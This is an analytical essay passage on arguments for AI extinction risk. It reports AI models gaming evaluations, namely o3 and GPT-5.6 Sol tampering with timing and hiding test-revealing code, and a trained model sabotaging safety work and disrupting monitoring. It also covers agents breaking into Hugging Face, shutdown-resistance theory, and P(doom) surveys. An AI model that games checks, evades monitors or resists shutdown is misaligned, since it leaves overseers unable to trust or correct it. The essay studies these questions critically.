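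*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to ordinary use. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. In the help-desk example, a system that goes from 20 solved problems a day to 15 is reward hacking, but one that goes from 10 to 15 is not, even if it also closes 60 requests dishonestly. The definition therefore excludes some of what people would call cheating.

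### What current models do

Unlike Sims's creatures, language models can usually identify what people want from them. The nonprofit METR, which grew out of an AI alignment research centre, tests how well AI models work on their own. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports on o3, an OpenAI model. Asked to make a program run faster, o3 wrote code that disabled part of the timing, then found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and returned it. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this followed the user's intention, and each time it answered no.

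To find cheating on research tasks, METR staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. On general software tasks, where scores could not exceed 1, another model flagged suspicious runs and people reviewed them. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on the software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the research tasks, and o3 cheated in every run of one of them. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring function. When METR compared the two methods on an older model, each missed cheating that the other caught, so the true rates may be higher.

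Instructions had little effect on cheating. METR ran o3 on one task 20 times with each of several prompts, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. These differences amount to a few runs each, so they may be due to chance. Human testers had a financial reason to score well, and METR knew of only one who cheated in the same way. But they also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

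METR called the cheating it had seen "relatively benign", because o3 was open about what it was doing and its broken programs were easy to spot. It was more worried about what models learn in training. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on this. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's own training tasks that they knew could be cheated on. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other ways, including deceiving people and disrupting monitoring. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

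Further training with human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary chats but not in more complex tasks. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. One explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who break one rule tend to break others. The experiment shows that cheating can spread into worse behaviour, but not how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the cheating methods.

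METR's test of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows that gaming also spoils the measurement of AI. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. It hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the tests it would face, for example. METR (2026) therefore published three estimates:

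| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them robust. What counts as cheating is a matter of judgment, and someone who wanted the model to look weak or powerful could choose the estimate that suited them. METR deserves credit for publishing all three. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

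METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and would presumably notice worse behavior too. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. That is a reasonable concern for a tester, but a critic can fairly object if people count both cheating and its absence as signs of danger. If seeing cheating raises the probability that AI is dangerous, not seeing it has to lower that probability, at least a little. METR's proposed solution is deeper access to companies' internal systems, so it can check whether well-behaved models are hiding anything.

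Rogero writes for MIRI, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, so his survey of recent cases may favor those that support its position. But some of his sources have other interests. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba wanted a better coding model, and found that when it blocked one way of looking up answers, its agents tried to get around the block. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working it out. Rogero also reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Two studies found that they generally do, with exceptions, and another found that they cheat less.

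The most serious case of specification gaming so far is the hack that OpenAI disclosed a week before the employees' letter of July 2026. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had nothing to do with the test of hacking ability the agents were taking. METR's investigators reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

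### What else the argument needs

All this is strong evidence that a capable system can pursue something its designers did not intend. It is not yet an argument that AI will cause human extinction, which needs at least four more premises:

1. Developers will still not have solved the problem when AI systems are far more capable than they are now.
2. Some system will have an unintended aim that extends beyond a single task or test.
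3. It will serve that aim by gathering resources and resisting correction.
4. People will notice too late, or will be unable to stop it.

The evidence is mixed on whether developers will solve the problem. Sims and Ofria fixed their measures within a single project, and companies have good commercial reasons to fix theirs, since customers don't want software that only appears to work. But more than a year after METR's report on o3, OpenAI's newer model cheated more. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it can also teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

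There is less evidence that these systems develop lasting aims. A program that gets a perfect score by returning an empty list does nothing further. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its test scores, so its cheating was presumably a habit left over from training. Such a habit causes problems, sometimes serious ones, but it doesn't give a machine aims that outlast the test. The Anthropic experiment is the best evidence that training on flawed measures can produce something broader, but the sabotage took place in tests that the researchers had set up.

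The premise about resources and resistance comes from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means. Bostrom and others have argued that this makes even a slightly wrong objective potentially catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the worry, wrote in 2022 that this had "yet to be rigorously established". The early cases do not support it, since Sims's creatures did nothing to stop him from changing the rules.

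These collections include only the cases of specification gaming that somebody noticed, so they don't show how often people notice it in time. People may have caught nearly every case, or only the obvious ones.

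## The power-seeking argument: proposed by insiders, tested by outsiders

The premise about resources and resistance comes mainly from two writers, and both had ties to the transhumanist movement.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, presented the idea in 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. He developed it in *The basic AI drives* (2008), a paper for an AGI conference whose proceedings Ben Goertzel, the Cosmist, helped to edit. Omohundro claimed that unless its designers took special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

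Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, was closer to the movement. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called Omohundro's papers pioneering and gave the two main claims the names people still use. The combined argument runs roughly like this:

1. An agent can combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
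2. A very capable machine could therefore have a goal that leaves out people's welfare.
3. For most goals, the machine is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and gains resources, technology and reasoning ability.
4. A capable machine would recognise this and would probably pursue those means. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
5. People can switch the machine off or change its goal, and they use resources that it could use, so it would have a reason to stop them.

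Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He claims only that such a machine is possible, not that anyone is likely to build it. He also allows exceptions to step 3, such as an agent that changes its own goal so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

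Bostrom's paper shows transhumanist influence. He imagines software agents swapping memories and skills until they resemble a "functional soup", and cites Alexander Chislenko, an Extropian. But none of the five steps depends on this passage. The theory behind them is older than the Extropians, since Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, derived his drives from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics, in which a rational agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value for it.

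### Turner's theorem

Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments in prose, while Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the question with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Alexander Turner was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University.

The simplest version needs only three states. A robot can be in room A, in room B or off. It can stay in a room or move to the other one, and it can enter the off state from either, but it can never leave it. Each state gives the robot a reward at every step. Starting in room A, the best it can do is go straight to the state with the highest reward and stay there. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the states:

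| Reward for off | Reward for room A | Reward for room B | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay in A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay in A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Move to B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Move to B |

The robot avoids shutdown in four cases out of six, although it is never rewarded for survival itself. With 99 rooms instead of two, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of cases.

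Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward the agent can earn from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the off state is 1/2, because the robot can get only one number there. The power of room A is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has.

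The general theorem compares two choices, one of which offers a relabelled copy of everything the other offers, and possibly more. Among all the ways to rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the choice with more options as favour the other. The proof swaps labels to pair each rearrangement that favours the smaller set of options with one that favours the larger set. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the majority can grow with the number of options. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

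The 2019 result assumes an environment with a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in and acts optimally, and a single shutdown state that the agent cannot leave. "Most" means most rearrangements, with each counting equally. Turner and colleagues say that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, which is the step that matters most for extinction. The 2022 paper relaxes the optimality assumption and covers many decision procedures that designers can redirect from one goal to another.

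### The off-switch game

Turner's robot treats shutdown as one more state with a fixed reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) had already studied a robot that treats it as information. This robot tries to give a person what she wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and leave her free to press the switch.

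Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it waits and she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 6. In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

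where U is the value of the action to her and π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead. Here Δ is 4. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove that Δ is never negative if the person is perfectly rational, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly a fraction p of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10p, which is better than acting at once as long as p is below 40%, the chance that the robot would be wrong if it went ahead without her. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will wait only if she errs less than 1% of the time. If it is completely sure, any chance that she will err is enough reason to disable the switch. This isn't always bad. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't have an off switch within the child's reach. *The AI off-switch problem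 as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the robot has to estimate the person's preferences from her messages. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

The game assumes one decision and a person who is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another way to learn her preferences might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself. Designers also can't make the robot as uncertain as possible about her preferences, because then it would be useless. The largest assumption is that the robot's aim is to give the person what she wants. Developers can't yet guarantee that, so the game describes a design to work towards.

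Together, the two results suggest that resistance to shutdown depends on how a machine represents its goal, and does not follow from intelligence alone. Groups that worry about extinction helped fund both, including the Long-Term Future Fund for Turner and Open Philanthropy for Hadfield-Menell's team. But a reader can check the six rows or the arithmetic without trusting any of them.

### Objections to the two theses

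In "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality" (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case uses "intelligence" in two senses. The forecast that machines will surpass us is about general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to reach a goal. If so, the two claims can't be premises of the same argument.

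This is a good objection to predicting superintelligence from a single scale of intelligence. It is weaker against the version of the argument that uses a list of abilities, because a machine that is better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could do great harm without examining its goal. Bostrom anticipated part of the objection when he wrote that even if some moral facts would motivate any fully rational agent, a system might be unable to grasp them and still be very powerful. Müller and Cannon could correctly reply that nobody has shown that a machine can plan at that level without reflecting on its goals, but nobody has shown that this is impossible either.

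The instrumental convergence thesis has attracted more criticism. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to driving. Drivers have many destinations, but almost all of them need to stop for fuel. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the milk.

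Gallow, a philosopher, assumes that a superintelligence has randomly chosen desires and asks which choices standard decision theory would make more likely than chance. He finds only three biases, towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or allow more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources as such, and concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

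One reply is that the third bias gives the thesis much of the support it needs. If ten errands are equally likely and nine of them require a car, nine agents in ten will begin by getting a car. In an online discussion of *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft, Gallow answers that acts which allow more choices also leave more to chance, so two of his biases conflict. He says he doesn't know which would be stronger in a particular decision.

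His second bias is also disputed. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that gives up its goal at noon pursues it in the morning and no longer has it in the afternoon, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. The natural reply is that if the agent foresees the change in the morning, preventing it is a means to a goal the agent still has.

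Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals and asks how far agents would go to get it. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that the case for an AI catastrophe requires a much stronger claim, which he calls catastrophic goal pursuit, that a wide range of agents would probably seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

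Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this point and observe that states that seek power don't usually destroy all their competitors. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because other states are often strong enough to make that dangerous to attempt. Defenders of the argument can also say that one system would be enough, but they would then have to explain why the other systems, and the people using them, could not stop it.

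Thorstad also thinks that current models understand human values too well to make the crude mistakes in the classic examples. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But this shows only that the model can describe the right choice, not that it would make it. o3 could also describe the right choice after cheating on METR's tests.

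### Objections to using the theorem

Thorstad disputes what Turner's proof shows about real machines, not the proof itself. He first questions modelling shutdown as a single state. Suppose a designer replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. In the three-state example, replacing off with four sheep-counting states gives six states, and the best one is in Dreamland for two thirds of reward assignments. The same counting method that implied most robots would avoid shutdown now implies that most would choose to leave the world alone. If that seems absurd because counting sheep is hardly different from being off, then the number of states the modeller draws is not a good guide to what a machine would do.

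His other main objection is to counting every rearrangement equally. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Most rearrangements of his values over a longer list of possible crimes would favour some crime, but he isn't honest by luck, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random, and training doesn't pick a model's values at random either. Turner and his co-authors similarly concede that an arbitrary reward function should favour power-seeking "in the absence of prior information", but that designers usually try to specify a good one. The disagreement is about how well training works, which the theorem doesn't address.

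Turner has doubted that trained systems resemble the agents in his proof. In "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" (2022), he argued that rewards in training strengthen whatever behaviour came before them, and that the trained system need not have reward as its goal. If he is right, a model could earn high rewards in training without being the kind of optimiser the 2019 theorem describes.

These objections do not refute the mathematics, and Gallow's calculation supports part of it, since he also finds a bias towards keeping options open. Neither he nor Thorstad is a complete outsider. Gallow wrote his draft during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, and the Global Priorities Institute, a longtermist centre in Oxford, released an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Their conclusions are more informative as a result, because researchers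 would presumably find it easier to agree with the institutions that support them.

### Tests of real models

In 2025 and 2026, several groups published tests in which AI models acted against instructions, for example by deceiving the people overseeing them or interfering with attempts to shut them down. Researchers say a model is scheming when it covertly pursues goals that people did not intend.

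In "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences in sign language, but when he reviewed the videotapes, he found that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts. Summerfield and his colleagues think that some scheming researchers make similar mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, describing models as if they had human motives, and often lacking a control condition or a clear theory of what would count as scheming.

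A test that tells a model to achieve its goal at all costs may be measuring obedience, so researchers also need a control condition without that instruction. Summerfield and his co-authors add that most of the papers were written by a small, close-knit group who already expected dangerous AI and might read too much into ambiguous behaviour. This is a failure on the bias test, though better experiments could correct it. The institute runs such tests itself, so it has no obvious reason to belittle them. The criticism dates from 2025 and applies less to events that nobody staged, such as the Hugging Face attack.

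### Does the argument separate from its founders?

Instrumental convergence passes the separability test because it still contains a testable claim about goal-directed systems when its transhumanism is removed, whereas racial typology has no testable claim left without its ranking. Turner's proof counts rearrangements of numbers, and the off-switch game involves only a person, a robot and a button. Gallow and Thorstad stated the thesis more precisely than Bostrom had, in order to dispute it, and neither had to assume that a posthuman future would be good.

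The claim is still uncertain for real systems, because nobody knows whether trained models will develop goals that last beyond a task, or how strongly they would pursue power when that conflicts with the rest of their training. Experiments could help with both questions. If a model resists shutdown in order to finish its work, it should resist less once the work is done. If it resists just as often afterward, the cause is probably something else, such as imitation of stories about rebellious machines.

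## Estimates of the chance of catastrophe and the biases they are open to

Researchers can test whether a model resists shutdown, but they can't run a trial to measure how likely AI is to end humanity, so estimates of that chance rely on people's opinions. People in the field call their own estimate P(doom), short for the probability of doom. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that 10% was "not unreasonable" and admitting that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

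### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley that began as a project of Yudkowsky's institute. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The researchers asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

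AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* shows that a quarter of the respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. The median doubled from 5%, but the mean hardly moved. People who are guessing tend to choose round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its answer.

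Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted for that round replied. If half of those who replied said 10% or more, the share of the whole group who would have said so could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, though it is probably not near either end. Grace and colleagues had paid respondents in 2023 and kept the invitation general, so that it would not appeal only to people with strong views about extinction. But researchers who find the subject silly may still be less willing to finish a long questionnaire about it.

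Self-selection can greatly affect estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which people who had come to a Harvard event about the danger were asked a similar question before it started and gave a median answer of about 50%. Medians also leave out people who think no number is justified. When the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg gave 60–80%, while others said too little is known to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

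Retelling adds further errors. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the median view as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", but the researchers' estimates also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing, including writing about these surveys, so their answers add no independent evidence.

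### Forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get forecasters to defend their estimates. The participants were 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, Tetlock's term for people who had been consistently better than others in earlier tournaments at predicting political events a year or so ahead. Over several months they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds. Because some forecasts ran to 2100, the organisers rewarded people partly for predicting other participants' forecasts.

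In 2026 the institute put questions about smaller disasters to its standing panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey it ran between 19 May and 10 June. The medians from these exercises differ enormously, mostly because the questions do:

| Who answered | What they were forecasting | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
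| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts on the 2026 panel | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters on the 2026 panel | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 70% |

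Other forecasters have given very different estimates. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that in 2023 nine "expert forecasters" estimated a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its organisers recruited 272 people with experience in AI or its governance. They could track the response rate for only some of the invitations, and 163 of those 826 people (20%) finished. This appears to be the study in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, which reports a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds safeguards. The study defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cost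 the United States $100 billion. A newspaper reader in the autumn of 2026 could therefore have seen 10% given as the chance of catastrophic harm by that definition within five years, of everyone's death within ten years, and of extinction or disempowerment at any time.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help them. To show how he reached his estimate, he split the danger into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened, so he could multiply the probabilities. The last two columns of this table change only his numbers for steps 3 and 5.

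| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | More worried | Less worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
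| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **20.6%** | **0.3%** |

Two changed opinions are enough to move the total from below the superforecasters' figure to well above the researchers' median. Lowering all six numbers by ten points would bring the total to 1.6%, and raising them by ten points (with the last capped at 100%) would bring it to nearly 13%. When Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own estimates of each step, David Thorstad's total was less than one in a million and Nate Soares of MIRI's was more than three in four. Carlsmith raised his own total to over 10% in 2022.

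People who fear AI more than Carlsmith does think that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the risk look too small. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won. Whatever got him past the early hurdles also helped him with the later ones, so 50% was too low for the later hurdles once he had reached them. Forecasters are also reluctant to give any step a 98% chance, even an obvious one, and each 80% they give instead lowers the total. A chain also counts only one route to disaster, and Carlsmith's leaves out the possibility that someone deliberately tells a machine to do harm.

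The opposite complaint is that every step is itself a guess. Nobody has better evidence for the 40% at step 5 than for the 5% at the end, but multiplying six guesses seems more rigorous than making one. A forecaster who already has a final figure in mind can unknowingly pick steps that produce it.

Both complaints seem right. Carlsmith's steps are more useful for finding where two people disagree than for measuring the risk, since a reader who thinks 5.1% is absurd has to say which step is wrong.

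### What the studies of bias found

Specialists usually give higher estimates than generalists. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports a similar gap in a 2012–2014 survey, where philosophers of AI and people in other speculative fields gave about a 20% chance of existential catastrophe and technical AI researchers gave about 7%. The specialists may know more, or people who already fear a danger may be more likely to study it. Nuclear specialists in the tournament also put extinction from nuclear war about seven times higher than the superforecasters did, which suggests that much of the gap is not specific to AI.

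On the 2026 panel, the superforecasters gave a higher chance than the experts did to a disaster killing 50 people, so they are not simply complacent about AI. They disagree with the experts about whether such disasters could grow to kill everyone.

The institute then tried to find out why people disagree. In 2023 it brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical, and had them read and argue for about eight weeks. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they weren't just misunderstanding one another. The organisers also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves,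 gather resources and avoid shutdown, but learning the answer would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. A large part of the dispute was about timing, since over a thousand years the sceptics gave very bad outcomes from AI a 30% chance and the worried group 40%.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion from public debate. They used language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, and found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could therefore help resolve most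 of the disagreement, if it were available.

The clearest evidence of bias is that estimates change with the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked some of its 2023 respondents about extinction or disempowerment from "human inability to control" advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself. But the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. The share of respondents giving more than 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the wording, according to IFLScience. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking researchers to put a probability on extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens it.

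Answers to questions about dates are even more sensitive to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that describing full automation in terms of tasks and in terms of occupations produced median dates more than 69 years apart.

Some people suspect that forecasters expect human-level AI just within their own lifetimes because they hope to see it or be saved by it. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute, and Kaj Sotala, who worked with Yudkowsky's, tested this on 95 predictions by comparing each predicted date with the year in which the forecaster could expect to die. The predictions did not cluster shortly before the expected deaths, as they would have if the suspicion were right. However, more than a third of the forecasters had placed AI between 15 and 25 years after the time of writing, which is close enough to interest an audience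 but too far away for anyone to check soon. Armstrong and Sotala tested only the effect of this one hope on predicted dates, and somebody who dreads AI might instead hope not to see it.

### Motives on both sides

People who fear AI and their critics accuse each other of believing what suits them. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists some of these accusations. Critics say that people who fear AI give probabilities without evidence and handle conflicts of interest badly. The people who fear it answer that critics call them names instead of giving sound arguments.

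Critics of the forecasts mention belonging more than any other motive. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suspect that giving a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the AI safety community a small world and notes that two of its most influential voices, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. About four in ten of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with about one in ten of the superforecasters. That fits the theory that belonging raises estimates, but it fits equally well with the theory that worried people seek out others who worry.

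In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only about a fifth had heard of instrumental convergence, and those who knew least about such ideas tended to worry least. Someone who thinks the ideas are sound will conclude that ignorance keeps people calm, while a critic will conclude that the literature attracts people who were already worried. To tell which is right, researchers would have to record people's estimates before and after they joined the AI safety community, and nobody seems to have done this.

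Funding and careers can also bias these estimates. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published twelve interviews, in one of which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her. Neel Nanda, who also works there, put the chance of extinction at no less than 10%, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced it. Believing in the danger makes his job important, although it also makes his employer look reckless. According to SMARTmania, Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and people with something to say were more likely to accept.

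Companies may gain from the fear of their products. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about the distant future attract investment for a long time because nobody can check them. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people warnings of catastrophe might be partly a marketing strategy. Marketing may explain why executives repeat the warnings, but it doesn't explain their origin well. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, ten months before he helped to launch OpenAI. Some employees have also given warnings at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. His refusal is good evidence that he believed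 his warnings, but he could still be mistaken.

Sceptics have motives too. AI companies that fear regulation have a reason to call extinction far-fetched, and in 2024 OpenAI and Meta both opposed the Californian bill on catastrophic risks. Researchers may not want to believe that their life's work is dangerous, a reluctance Bengio has described in himself. TVW reports that LeCun told an interviewer the biggest danger is a few companies or governments controlling AI. Someone who believes this has a political reason to resist estimates that would justify restricting access to AI.

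There is little evidence that any of these motives changed a particular estimate. They plausibly influence who enters a field, who stays and who speaks in public, but the only distortion anyone seems to have shown by experiment is the effect of wording.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published in their newsletter in 2024, makes the fullest case against letting these numbers guide policy. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways:

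- Past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough.
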